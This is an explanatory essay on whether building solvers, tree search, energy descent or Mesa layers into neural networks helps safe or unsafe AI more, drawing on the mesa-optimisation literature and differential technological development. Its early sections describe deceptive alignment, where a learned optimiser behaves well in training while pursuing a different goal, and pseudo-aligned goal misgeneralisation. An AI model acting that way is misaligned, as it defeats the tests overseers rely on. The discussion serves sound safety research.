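# Does building optimisers into neural networks speed up safe AI or unsafe AI more?

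## Built-in and learned optimisers: the question

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers set the weights by choosing a measure of success and running a training procedure, usually gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the score. Once trained, most networks turn an input into an output through a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. But engineers have built a solver, a tree search or a fitting routine into some networks, so these networks compare candidate answers against a measure of quality each time they run.

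These designs interest AI safety researchers because training might also produce such a search procedure without anyone having written it. The developers would then have a system that competently pursues a goal, with no record of what that goal is. Building the search in explicitly could avoid this problem. It could also make AI systems more capable, including the ones nobody knows how to control. The dispute is over which effect is larger.

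### What counts as an optimiser

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimiser by what goes on inside it. Under this definition, a system is an optimiser if it internally searches a space of options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent qualifies, with possible settings of the weights as its options and the training score as its objective. A planning program also qualifies, with plans as its options.

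A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't search through alternatives to do so. Its designer did the searching, and the cap is the result. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about image classifiers. Training selects them for low error, but they generally don't do any searching themselves when they classify a photograph.

Good results alone therefore cannot show that a system is an optimiser. The paper uses the term "behavioural objective" for the goal an observer can infer from how a thing behaves. Everything has one, including bricks and bottle caps, but it can be uninformative, since a bottle cap's behavioural objective is just to behave like a bottle cap.

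In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (AXRP, 2021), Hubinger called optimisation notoriously difficult to define and mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" (roughly, treating a system as having beliefs and goals where that helps to predict it) as one of several attempts. He described his own paper's definition as very mechanistic. That suits a question about architecture, since engineers who write a tree search know that they have written a search, but it is much harder to apply to a system produced by training. The 2019 paper concedes that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer", and that people can read so little from a network's weights that they would struggle to say whether a given model is one. In a footnote, Hubinger and his co-authors also say they assume that search gives a system a coherent goal. They think this reasonable, but do not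 know whether search is necessary or sufficient for having such a goal.

### Two optimisers and two objectives

If training produces a network that itself optimises, the *base optimiser* is the training procedure and the *learned optimiser* is the trained network, which runs a search that nobody wrote. Hubinger and colleagues call the learned optimiser a mesa-optimiser, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", because it sits one level below the training procedure. The term refers to the whole network and the kind of algorithm it runs. They warn against picturing a small agent hidden inside the network.

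Each optimiser has its own objective. Engineers write the base objective or train a separate model to supply it. Nobody writes the learned objective, which is whatever criterion happened to yield good scores during training. Several different criteria may yield equally good scores.

The paper's example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. Its base objective is

$$O_{\text{base}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reaches a door, } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

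In every training maze the doors happen to be red. On those mazes a different objective gives the same rewards:

$$O_{\text{alt}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reaches something red, } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

No amount of training on red doors can show whether the agent has learned to seek doors or red objects, because both goals produce the same behaviour there. In a maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, the agent may go to the blue door, travel efficiently to a red object every time, or, as a footnote in the paper points out, fail to find its way anywhere. The agent that heads for red objects worries people because it still navigates well but doesn't pursue the goal its makers trained it for. An agent with the wrong goal and poor navigation would mostly fail to reach that goal.

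*Inner alignment* means that a learned optimiser's objective matches the objective engineers trained the network on. The agent that seeks red things lacks it, although it performed perfectly in training; the paper calls such an agent "pseudo-aligned". *Outer alignment* means that the training objective matches what the programmers wanted. If they wanted the agent to leave the building and some of the doors open onto cupboards, then rewarding it for reaching doors was a failure of outer alignment, and an agent with perfect inner alignment would still pursue the wrong objective.

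Hubinger and colleagues also offer biological evolution as an analogy, though they say it would not survive close scrutiny. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, and in humans it produced brains that plan and choose by their own criteria. Some people decide not to have children and are often quite satisfied with that choice, even though it is a failure by evolution's standard.

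The paper separates two dangers. The first is that a network might contain a powerful optimiser that its makers never intended, and take extreme actions to maximise its objective. The second is that its makers might accept that the network optimises but find that it optimises for the wrong thing. A particularly bad version of the second is *deceptive alignment*, in which a capable learned optimiser behaves during training as though it had the intended objective because doing so serves a different one. Behavioural tests would then be weak evidence, since such a system would behave well when tested.

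All of this was theory in 2019. The authors wrote that the systems of the day did not produce dangerous learned optimisers, and that they expected them mainly in more advanced systems. They argued that varied tasks and a training bias towards compact solutions would make them more likely. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a later forum post, disputes the argument from compactness.

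### Who writes the search, and who writes the objective

An optimiser has two parts, a search algorithm and an objective, and engineers can write each part themselves or leave it to training. Three of the four combinations matter for the dispute.

Training may produce both the planning and the goals. The human brain is the usual example, if evolution counts as training, since nobody wrote its planning or its goals. Examples among artificial systems are less certain. One candidate is a recurrent network (a network that carries information forward from step to step) trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. *RNNs Learn to Plan in Sokoban*, a July 2024 post, reports that such networks learn to plan. But a network could plan without running a search guided by an explicit objective, and it would then not meet the 2019 definition.

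Engineers may instead write the search and let training supply the objective. AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that plays chess, shogi and Go, comes close to this. Its tree search is ordinary code that explores possible continuations of a game, concentrating on the promising ones. A neural network trained by self-play largely determines which continuations count as promising by estimating how good each position is. The example is not exact, because engineers wrote in the rules of the game, which define a win. But a search that stops well short of checkmate has to rely on the learned estimates.

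Lastly, engineers may write both parts. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, used a search program written by its engineers and scored positions with a formula they had also mostly written by hand. Inner alignment is hardly an issue here, since the objective didn't come from training. The engineers may still have chosen a bad objective, which is the outer alignment problem.

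(A network can also learn the search while engineers hand it the objective, as when researchers train one network to improve the training of another. Hubinger and colleagues call this meta-optimisation and set it aside, because there optimising is the assigned task. Their concern is a network that takes up optimisation as a means to some other task.)

A *built-in optimiser*, also called "hard-coded" or "engineered" optimisation, is any optimisation procedure that engineers write into the architecture, wherever its objective comes from. Most of the dispute concerns built-in optimisers with learned objectives. Few people see a new problem in having a computer pursue an objective that engineers can write down in full. But nobody can write down the full objective for most of what people want from advanced AI, so the system has to learn it in training.

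In the maze example, writing the search themselves makes the objective easier for engineers to inspect, but does not by itself correct it. Suppose they program the path-finding and leave the network only to score each square. If all the doors in training were red, the network may give its high scores to red squares, and even a flawless path-finder will then take the agent to the wrong object. But the engineers know exactly which numbers the path-finder maximises, so they can print those numbers for a maze with blue doors before the agent takes a step. If training had produced both the search and the objective, they would first have to find where in the weights the objective was, if it was anywhere in particular.

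Squares in a maze are an easy case, though. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system called TreeQN, whose designers built in a tree search over *latent* states, which are internal codes the network learns for situations in its environment. Printing a score for each latent state is no harder than printing one for each square, but it is harder to know what the state stands for.

### Where the question came from

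"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) gives only one short paragraph to the idea that built-in optimisers might help with safety. It follows a discussion of which features of a network and its training make a learned optimiser more likely, such as a large capacity or the ability to store intermediate results. The paper suggests that one possible remedy is to hard-code the optimisation, so that the learned part of the system "provides only the objective function and not the optimization algorithm". The more optimising the hard-coded part does, the less the learned part needs to do. For example, a built-in Monte Carlo tree search (AlphaZero's method) might reduce the benefit of a learned optimiser.

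The claim concerns only the first of the paper's two dangers, that a network acquires an optimiser its makers never intended. It does not imply that training will give the built-in search the right objective. It is also a conjecture about incentives that no experiment supports. The reasoning is that if a network already has a good search available, developing another would improve its performance less. TreeQN, an optimiser by design, is the kind of architecture that might reduce the problem, but the paper also uses it to illustrate what a learned optimiser might look like, imagining a more general network that learns a similar algorithm unaided.

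The question about speeding up safe and unsafe AI came later, in a note that David A. Dalrymple (davidad) posted in early 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The newest paper on the note's reading list is from 7 January of that year. Dalrymple had spent a morning looking for research in which people deliberately put optimisers inside neural networks because it seemed a good way to solve their problems. He wanted work that built the optimisation algorithm into the architecture and let training determine what to do with it, so he excluded attempts to get a general-purpose network to learn such an algorithm.

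Dalrymple concluded that research on built-in optimisers is plausibly a case, if a weak one, of differential technological development, the idea that people should speed up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. (*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom.) Dalrymple thought the research would speed up both safe and unsafe AI, but safe AI more, assuming that building in the optimiser does not reduce performance. He also granted that a network with a built-in optimiser could still learn another one, and hoped only that the built-in optimiser might be one of several components that together ruled out deceptive alignment.

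Dalrymple was not sure enough to recommend that anyone work on it, but called it a good direction "to be aware of and occasionally glance at". He went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the British funding agency ARIA, and announced in April 2026 that he was leaving. *Alignment with Awakening*, a later interview by The Cognitive Revolution, presents him as having since turned to a quite different approach.

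Dalrymple's note does not define "safe AI" or "unsafe AI", and the answer depends on what the terms cover. Here *safe AI* means capable systems whose goals developers can specify and check, and *unsafe AI* means equally capable systems for which they cannot do this. The definitions hold capability equal because otherwise a design that is easy to control only because it can do very little would count as a success. They also ignore intentions, so a system that does exactly what a malicious owner specified counts as "safe", however much harm it does. A finding that some line of research favours safe AI would therefore not by itself show that the research is good for the world.

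There are three main answers to the question. One is to pursue the research, on the ground that it makes advanced systems easier to specify and check. Another is to avoid it, because it would make AI more capable in general, for careful and careless developers alike. The third, and the nearest to Dalrymple's own, is to watch the field without adding to it. People who accept the same definitions can still choose different answers because they disagree about four matters of fact. The first is whether a network with a built-in optimiser will also learn another one of its own. The second is whether developers can in practice inspect and steer a built-in optimiser better than a learned one, given that its objective may be learned too. The third is whether networks of this kind perform well enough to be chosen over general-purpose ones. The fourth is who gains most once the results are public,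 since a better solver is available both to developers who care about control and to those who do not.

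## How an optimiser is built into a neural network

Gradient descent needs a derivative for every weight, which measures how much the network's error would change if that weight increased slightly. Software computes these derivatives by backpropagation, working backwards from the error to the weights. This is easy for ordinary layers because each is a short formula. A solver or a tree search is harder to differentiate because it may loop many times and stop at a point that depends on the input. Engineers who put one into a network therefore have to write the optimiser and also find some way to train the weights around it.

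The four designs below differ in how they handle training and in how much of the objective is learned. The second difference matters more for the safety argument.

### Layers that solve an optimisation problem

Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, proposed a layer whose output is the solution of a small optimisation problem. Theirs is a quadratic program:

$$\text{minimise } \tfrac12 z^\top Q z + q^\top z \quad \text{subject to} \quad Az = b,\; Gz \le h.$$

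Here $z$ is the list of numbers the layer outputs, $Q$ and $q$ define the objective, and the other symbols define the constraints. Engineers choose this form and write the solver. They can fix each symbol except $z$ by hand, let training set it as an ordinary weight, or have an earlier layer compute it for each input.

A case with one variable and one limit shows how it works:

$$\text{minimise } \tfrac12 z^2 - \theta z \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \le 1,$$

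where $\theta$ comes from earlier in the network. Without the limit the answer would be $z = \theta$, because the slope of the objective, $z - \theta$, is zero there. With the limit the answer is $z^\star = \min(\theta, 1)$. If $\theta$ is 0.4 the layer outputs 0.4, and if $\theta$ is 3 it outputs 1.

To get the derivative, Amos and Kolter use the conditions that any solution has to satisfy, known as the KKT conditions. These bring in an extra number $\lambda \ge 0$, which measures how hard the solution presses against the limit:

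$$z - \theta + \lambda = 0, \qquad \lambda (z - 1) = 0.$$

The second equation requires either that $\lambda$ is zero or that $z$ sits exactly on the limit. Now change $\theta$ by a tiny amount $d\theta$. Both equations must still hold afterwards, so

$$dz + d\lambda = d\theta, \qquad \lambda\, dz + (z-1)\, d\lambda = 0.$$

At $\theta = 0.4$, we have $z = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 0$. The second equation then gives $d\lambda = 0$, so $dz = d\theta$ and the derivative is 1. At $\theta = 3$, we have $z = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, so the same equation gives $dz = 0$ and the derivative is 0. The calculation is the same however the solver found $z$ and $\lambda$.

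At $\theta = 1$ the second equation becomes $0 = 0$ and the derivative has no single value. Amos and Kolter prove that, under mild conditions, a randomly chosen setting has zero probability of being such a point. Software still needs a rule for these points, and Agrawal, Amos and colleagues use a least-squares solution of the equations in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (2019). For the pair above, the smallest such solution gives a slope of one half.

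The output never exceeds 1, even for values of $\theta$ that never came up in training, because the solver enforces the limit and the earlier layers can only change $\theta$. The limit can also hinder training. Suppose the right output for some input is 0.5 but the earlier layers produce $\theta = 3$. The layer outputs 1 and the derivative is 0, so that example produces no gradient through this layer to lower $\theta$.

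Larger problems work the same way, with matrices in place of single numbers. Amos and Kolter's solver already has to factorise (break into simpler pieces) essentially the same matrix used to compute the derivatives, so the backward pass adds almost no computation. Solving the problem takes much more, and the amount grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints. In 2017, Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at fewer than about 1,000 variables.

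Engineers can write the constraints or let the network learn them from data. Amos and Kolter gave a network 9,000 small (4×4) Sudoku puzzles with their solutions, but not the rules. The layer was a generic quadratic program that took the puzzle as $q$ and had to learn the constraint matrix $A$. It learned most of the correct constraints within three passes through the data. A solver enforces learned constraints as strictly as written ones, but people have to work out what the learned ones are from the matrix.

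A learned matrix can sometimes be interpreted. In another experiment, the layer learned to remove noise from a signal, starting from a random matrix. After training, the matrix looked much like the one engineers write by hand for this purpose, which subtracts each point of the signal from its neighbour. The layer's accuracy was poor, so this result shows only that the matrix was legible. But many matrices describe the same problem. Doubling one row of $A$ and the matching entry of $b$ changes the numbers but not the solution, so there may be no tidy version for training to reach.

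Agrawal and colleagues widened the method from quadratic programs to a large class of *convex* problems, roughly those with a bowl-shaped objective, where a solver cannot get stuck at a merely local best. Engineers write the problem in something close to ordinary mathematical notation. One of the paper's examples is

$$\text{minimise } \|Fx - g\|_2 + \lambda \|x\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \ge 0,$$

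where the rest of the network can supply $F$, $g$ and $\lambda$. Software converts this to a standard form, calls a solver and converts the answer back. The conversions are simple linear maps (plus constants), so the only hard derivative is that of the solver's answer, which again comes from the optimality conditions. Engineers can therefore swap in any solver that accepts the standard form. Here a reader can see the whole problem in a few lines of code, and only has to go to the trained network for the values of the parameters.

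### Tree search guided by learned evaluations

AlphaZero's designers avoided differentiating the search at all. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, that takes a board position $s$ and gives two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s).$$

The vector $\mathbf{p}$ holds a probability for each move, and $v$ is an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the move probabilities limit the breadth of the tree and the value limits its depth.

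During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, set out the steps of a simulation for MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, whose search is very similar. A simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree, at each point taking the move $a$ with the highest value of

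$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average value of the simulations through this move, $P$ is the network's probability for it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The factor $c$ starts at about 1.25 and grows very slowly. The first term favours moves that have done well so far, and the second favours moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has not yet tried much.

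Suppose a position has two legal moves, values run from 0 to 1, and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has had 80 of them, with an average value of 0.6 and a probability of 0.6. Move B has had 20, with an average value of 0.5 and a probability of 0.4. Move A scores $0.6 + 0.09 = 0.69$ and move B scores $0.5 + 0.24 = 0.74$. The next simulation therefore tries B, although A has the higher average value.

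When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it and runs the network on it to get $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$. The search then goes back up the path and updates the averages. If the new position under move B has a value of 0.2, B's average falls from 0.5 to $(20 \times 0.5 + 0.2)/21$, or about 0.49. After the last simulation, the program plays the most visited move. During training, it instead picks a move at random, with probability proportional to the move's visits.

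To train the network, AlphaZero plays against itself. The rules give each finished game a result $z$ of −1, 0 or +1, and gradient descent lowers

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + k\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is each move's share of the visits in the search. The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's own preferences, and the third, whose strength $k$ sets, keeps the weights small. The search thus only produces targets for the network to match, and no derivative ever has to pass through it.

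Engineers gave AlphaZero very little besides the search and the rules. Silver and colleagues list the grid layout of the board, the typical number of legal moves (which sets how much random exploration to add) and a cut-off for games that run too long. AlphaZero learned $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$ through training.

MuZero removes even the game's rules from the tree. Its network has three parts. The first turns the observations so far (the board, or the screen of an Atari game) into a hidden state, a block of numbers similar to TreeQN's latent states. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third gives move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. The program then searches through hidden states, using the rules only to find the legal moves in the actual current position. Deeper in the tree, the search can include illegal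 moves or continue past the end of the game, though the network learns to do little of either.

Schrittwieser and colleagues train all three parts together. They take a stretch of recorded play, run the model forward for five steps along the actions the program actually took, and penalise errors in the predicted reward, value and move probabilities. The procedure doesn't require a hidden state to look like a board, and they write that the state has "no semantics of environment state attached".

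The move from AlphaZero to MuZero hardly changes the search code, but it leaves engineers able to interpret less of the search. In both systems they can print the tree, which shows the moves considered, how often the search tried each one, and the value it assigned. In AlphaZero they can also set up the position at any point in the tree and judge whether its value is sensible. In MuZero they have only the sequence of actions and a block of numbers computed by the network. For chess they could replay the moves on a real board, but MuZero is intended for settings without a simulator. The objective also changes, because the trained network predicts every reward and value in MuZero's tree, even at the end of a game.

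### Energy-based models: descending a learned score

AlphaZero searches over moves, which are discrete. When the answer is a list of continuous numbers, such as the pixels of an image, a program can search by following a slope. An *energy-based model* is a network that takes an input $x$ and a candidate answer $y$ and returns a single number, the energy $E_w(x, y)$, which should be low when the answer suits the input ($w$ stands for the weights). In the version that matters here, the program starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it:

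$$y_{k+1} = y_k - \alpha\, \frac{\partial E_w(x, y_k)}{\partial y}.$$

This is gradient descent again, but it changes the answer $y$ while the weights stay fixed. To clean up a noisy photograph, for example, $y$ could start as the noisy version and move step by step towards an image that the network assigns a lower energy.

A simple example uses $E_w(x,y) = \tfrac12 (y - wx)^2$, with $x = 1$, a learned weight $w = 2$ and a step size $\alpha = \tfrac12$. Starting from $y = 0$, gradient descent moves the answer to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching the minimum at $y = 2$. A realistic energy function is a deep network with many local minima, and the descent ends in whichever one it reaches.

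Such a model can be trained in at least two ways. In their survey of earlier work, Amos and Kolter describe methods that shape the energy directly, so that it is low around the observed data and high elsewhere. Another method, called *unrolling*, treats each step of the descent as one more layer and backpropagates through all of them. In the toy case, the answer after three steps is $0.875\,wx$, so its derivative with respect to $w$ is $0.875\,x$, whereas the derivative of the true minimum is $x$. Unrolling therefore gives the exact derivative of the three-step answer but only approximates the derivative of the true minimum. Amos and Kolter also point out that unrolling makes the network substantially larger and that deep energy-based models can be unstable to train.

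Engineers write very little of the objective in this design. They set the descent rule, the starting point and the number of steps, and they choose the shape of the network that computes the energy, but training determines which answers get low energy. The examples that Amos and Kolter survey also have no constraints. This makes the design a very pure case of a search written by engineers with a learned objective.

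When a network computes the energy that an optimiser minimises, the objective is explicit but can still be hard to understand. Anyone can compute the energy of a particular answer, or compare two answers to see which has the lower energy. But the formula for the energy is the whole network, so to find out what sort of answer has the lowest energy, an engineer more or less has to run the search and look. If training has given some strange answer a very low energy, the engineer couldn't tell from the code beforehand.

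### Layers that fit a model to the context

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. The *Mesa layer* helps it do this by refitting a small statistical model to the preceding tokens each time a new one arrives. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues introduced the layer in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), after finding signs that Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, learn to do something similar on their own when trained on synthetic sequences. The layer's name is confusing because it comes from "mesa-optimiser", a term for an optimiser that a model learns in training, whereas engineers write this one.

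For each token $i$, the layer uses matrices learned in training to compute three vectors from the token's internal representation: a key $k_i$, a value $v_i$ and a query $q_i$. Each key-value pair serves as a worked example, with $k_i$ as the input and $v_i$ as the correct output, and the current query $q_t$ is a new input. The small model is a matrix $\Phi$ that maps keys to values, and the layer's output is $\Phi q_t$. Ordinary Transformer layers also have keys, values and queries, but use them to take a weighted average of the values.

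von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, define the best matrix at time $t$ as

$$\hat\Phi_t = \arg\min_\Phi \; \tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^{t} \zeta_{ti}\, \|v_i - \Phi k_i\|^2 + \tfrac12 \operatorname{Tr}(\Phi \Lambda \Phi^\top).$$

The sum measures how badly $\Phi$ fits the examples so far. The weights $\zeta_{ti}$ let the layer discount older examples, and the last term, the regulariser, penalises large entries in $\Phi$ so that it doesn't chase noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives a closed form:

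$$\hat\Phi_t = G_t (H_t + \Lambda)^{-1}, \qquad G_t = \sum_{i=1}^t \zeta_{ti}\, v_i k_i^\top, \qquad H_t = \sum_{i=1}^t \zeta_{ti}\, k_i k_i^\top.$$

$G_t$ and $H_t$ are running totals, so the layer can update them at each token, discard the token, and still get the best fit to the entire sequence.

As an example with single numbers in place of vectors, let the keys be 1 and 2, their values 2 and 3, and the regulariser 1, with no forgetting. Then $G = 2 \times 1 + 3 \times 2 = 8$ and $H = 1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, so the fitted slope is $8/(5+1)$, about 1.33, and a query of 3 returns 4. If the layer gave the older example half the weight of the newer one, the slope would be $7/5.5$, about 1.27, and the same query would return about 3.8.

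Two designs that use less compute show what the fitting adds. Plain linear attention keeps only the total $G$ and returns $Gq = 8 \times 3 = 24$. It doesn't divide this total by anything, so large keys inflate the answer. The *delta rule* corrects the slope a little after each example, in proportion to the error. With a step size of 0.1 and a starting slope of 0, the first example moves the slope to $0.1 \times (2 - 0) \times 1 = 0.2$. For the second example, the layer predicts 0.4 but the value is 3, so the slope moves to $0.2 + 0.1 \times 2.6 \times 2 = 0.72$. A query of 3 then returns 2.16. Going over the same two examples many times would bring the slope to about 1.57, close to the best fit without a regulariser (1.6), but the layer processes each example only once.

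These numbers exaggerate the differences. In the models that von Oswald and colleagues trained in 2025, the Mesa layer and most of the layers they compare it with rescale keys and queries to length one, which removes the inflation that produced the 24.

Actual keys have many dimensions (128 in the larger MesaNet models), so $H_t + \Lambda$ is a matrix, and inverting it for every token would be slow. The 2023 version of the layer updated the inverse from one token to the next. In the scalar example, the inverse goes from 1 to 1/2 to the 1/6 found above. Each update depends on the previous one, so this method wastes the parallel hardware used in training. It also becomes numerically unstable when the layer forgets old examples.

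The 2025 version never computes an inverse. It looks for the vector $x$ that satisfies $(H_t + \Lambda)\,x = q_t$ and returns $G_t x$. The method is *conjugate gradient*, a standard solver from the 1950s:

1. Guess $x$ by dividing each entry of the query by the matching diagonal entry of the matrix.
2. Compute the residual, $r = q_t - (H_t + \Lambda)\,x$, which shows how far the guess is from solving the equation.
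3. Move $x$ in the direction of the residual, by the distance that helps most.
4. Compute the new residual, combine it with the previous direction so that the next step doesn't undo the last one, and repeat until the residual is small enough or the steps run out.

Take a single key $(1,1)$, the identity matrix as regulariser, and the query $(1,0)$. The matrix is then

$$H + \Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

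The first guess is $(0.5, 0)$. One step gives $(0.5, -0.25)$, and a second gives the exact answer, $(2/3, -1/3)$. Ignoring rounding errors, the method needs at most as many steps as there are dimensions, and it usually gets close much earlier. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their models with 30 steps. They can also let the solver stop by itself, so that harder sequences get more steps.

The Mesa layer is in effect an OptNet layer without constraints, and it is trained in the same way as the solver layers. The derivatives are computed from the solution, which takes one more solve with the same matrix. Engineers fix the squared-error objective and the solver, while training sets the regulariser, the matrices that produce keys, values and queries, and the "gates" that control how much weight each token gets and how quickly old tokens fade. According to the 2025 paper, training discovers the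 objectives that the layer optimises but not the optimisers.

The 2023 paper points out that the objective gives keys, values and queries a "precise, interpretable role". This is true of the formula, and an engineer can write down the exact regression problem that the layer solved at any token. But the problem consists of learned vectors, and the engineer can know that $v_i$ is the target for $k_i$ without knowing what either represents. A network also contains many such layers, each fitting several models side by side, with ordinary learned layers in between.

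The Mesa layer's objective also differs in kind from AlphaZero's. The layer searches for a matrix that fits the recent past, and a perfect fit does not by itself favour any action over another. The layer still meets the 2019 definition of an optimiser, with matrices as its options and squared error as its objective. This does not settle whether the surrounding network pursues goals, and if it does, we could not identify them from the Mesa layer's objective.

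In all four designs engineers write the algorithm. They differ much more in the objective:

| Design | Who writes the algorithm | Where the objective comes from | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver layer (OptNet, convex layers) | Engineers | Engineers write the form; training sets some or all of the parameters, sometimes including the constraints | Yes, for the parts engineers wrote; learned parameters take work and may have no tidy form |
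| Tree search (AlphaZero, MuZero) | Engineers, though MuZero's search runs on a learned model of the game | In AlphaZero the rules score finished games and a trained network scores other positions; in MuZero the network supplies every score in the tree | Moves and scores, yes; positions in AlphaZero but not MuZero's hidden states; the reasons for a score, no |
| Energy-based model | Engineers | Almost entirely training | The score of any one answer, yes; the function as a whole, no |
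| Mesa layer | Engineers | Engineers fix squared error; training determines the examples it fits and their weights | The formula and its numbers, yes; what the vectors stand for, mostly no |

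## Differential technological development: choosing what to speed up

Dalrymple expected research on built-in optimisers to bring both safe and unsafe AI closer. People who favour *differential technological development* judge such work by whether it helps the technologies that reduce a danger arrive early enough compared with the ones that create it.

### Why order matters if bans leak

In a 2002 paper that Nielsen quotes and discusses, Nick Bostrom thought that nobody could reliably stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. Rules that people sometimes break may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if it released a nanobot that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps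 the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous.

Nielsen finds this too dismissive of bans. The locks on his house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Opponents of nuclear power did not stop it altogether, but they plausibly made some types of nuclear technology so expensive that nobody developed them.

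Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* reviews many attempts to restrict technologies, from margarine to blinding lasers. He finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. None of the bans he reviewed was completely effective. In the 1990s, for example, the US government used export controls to try to limit the spread of strong encryption, but they largely failed because code is easy to copy and move.

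Built-in optimisers resemble encryption in this respect, since a solver layer consists of some mathematics and a modest amount of code. But Sandberg also observes that bans affect research and commercialisation more than the technologies themselves, because researchers mostly work in the open and depend on funding and prestige. Disapproval could therefore slow this field even though a ban could not keep its results from anyone.

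In the same 2002 passage, Bostrom named superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a technology especially worth promoting. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help with other dangers. For instance, it would speed up nanotechnology and so shorten the period in which dangerous replicators existed without adequate defences. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

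Nielsen replies that if superintelligence helped attackers more than defenders, it would simply make things worse. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development, and wonders how far such verdicts depend on which danger people happen to be discussing. In 2002 many worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI, and by 2024 it was the other way round. (He also finds it at least plausible that developing the necessary defences will require superintelligence.)

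Bostrom's comment on mixed cases applies more closely to built-in optimisers. He held that developments which advance offence and defence equally are neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them and so gain a lead. That is true if only offence and defence matter, but not if another safeguard, such as a law or an inspection regime, needs a fixed number of years and the developments leave it less time.

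### From wisdom to risk-sensitive innovation

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed a broader goal, *differential intellectual progress*. They wanted society to increase its wisdom, philosophical sophistication and understanding of risks faster than its technological power. Brian Tomasik expanded on the idea in a 2013 essay.

The broader version is useful here because research on built-in optimisers produces knowledge as well as software. An experiment on whether a network with a tree search also learns to plan by itself would help people understand a risk, even if nobody ever used the network. A solver that runs twice as fast would not add to that understanding, though it might come from the same laboratory. It may therefore be a mistake to seek a single verdict on the whole field.

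A group at Oxford then brought Bostrom's idea into the academic literature on responsible innovation, and made more modest claims for it as they revised their paper. The first version, *Differential technology development* (2022), presents it as a principle. In a revision, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) call it "one lens" for generating policy options, which people should then assess more broadly. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), renames the approach. It recommends considering all the technologies that affect a particular risk, perhaps delaying those that increase it, and favouring defensive, safety or substitute technologies.

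Sandberg, one of the group, explains these classes in his chapter. A *safety technology* modifies the risky technology so that it does less harm, as carbon capture does for a coal-fired power station. A *defensive technology* reduces the risk without modifying the risky technology. His examples are seat belts and airbags, which don't change the car's basic technology, though this is arguable because they are parts of the car. A *substitute technology* provides the same benefits with less risk, as solar power does for fossil fuels.

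Built-in optimisers look most like a substitute. Someone who wants a system that plans could write the search and train only the evaluations, instead of training a large network until it plans by itself. If the engineered version works and is easier to check, it replaces something riskier. Built-in optimisers could also work as a safety technology by making the rest of the network less dangerous, if Hubinger and colleagues were right to conjecture that a network with a good search already available is less likely to learn another.

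Built-in optimisers don't work as a defensive technology. Airbags give people some protection from others' bad driving, but using a built-in optimiser protects nobody from a competitor who trains an opaque planner. Safety technologies and substitutes reduce risk only where people adopt them, and adoption can be slow even when it is required. Sandberg mentions the electronic locks that began to reduce the risk of misuse of American nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The locks were mandatory, but the military resented them, delayed fitting them for years, and may have set some of the codes to all zeros.

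Solar panels reduce emissions only to the extent that people burn less fuel because of them. Similarly, replacing one layer of a language model with a Mesa layer doesn't replace a system of the unsafe type with one of the safe type if the rest of the network is still as free to learn an optimiser of its own. A good solver may well even improve a network that also contains a learned optimiser, whereas solar panels don't make coal power more efficient.

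Sandberg also warns that people may choose an appealing alternative to a safety measure, one that leaves the risk unchanged. An energy-based model might be such an alternative. Its search is ordinary code that anyone can read, which could reassure people, but its objective is an entire trained network.

### Foresight and control over timing

Sandbrink and his co-authors say the approach is useful in practice only if people can anticipate or identify what a technology will do and can change when it arrives relative to others. They conclude that both are sometimes possible.

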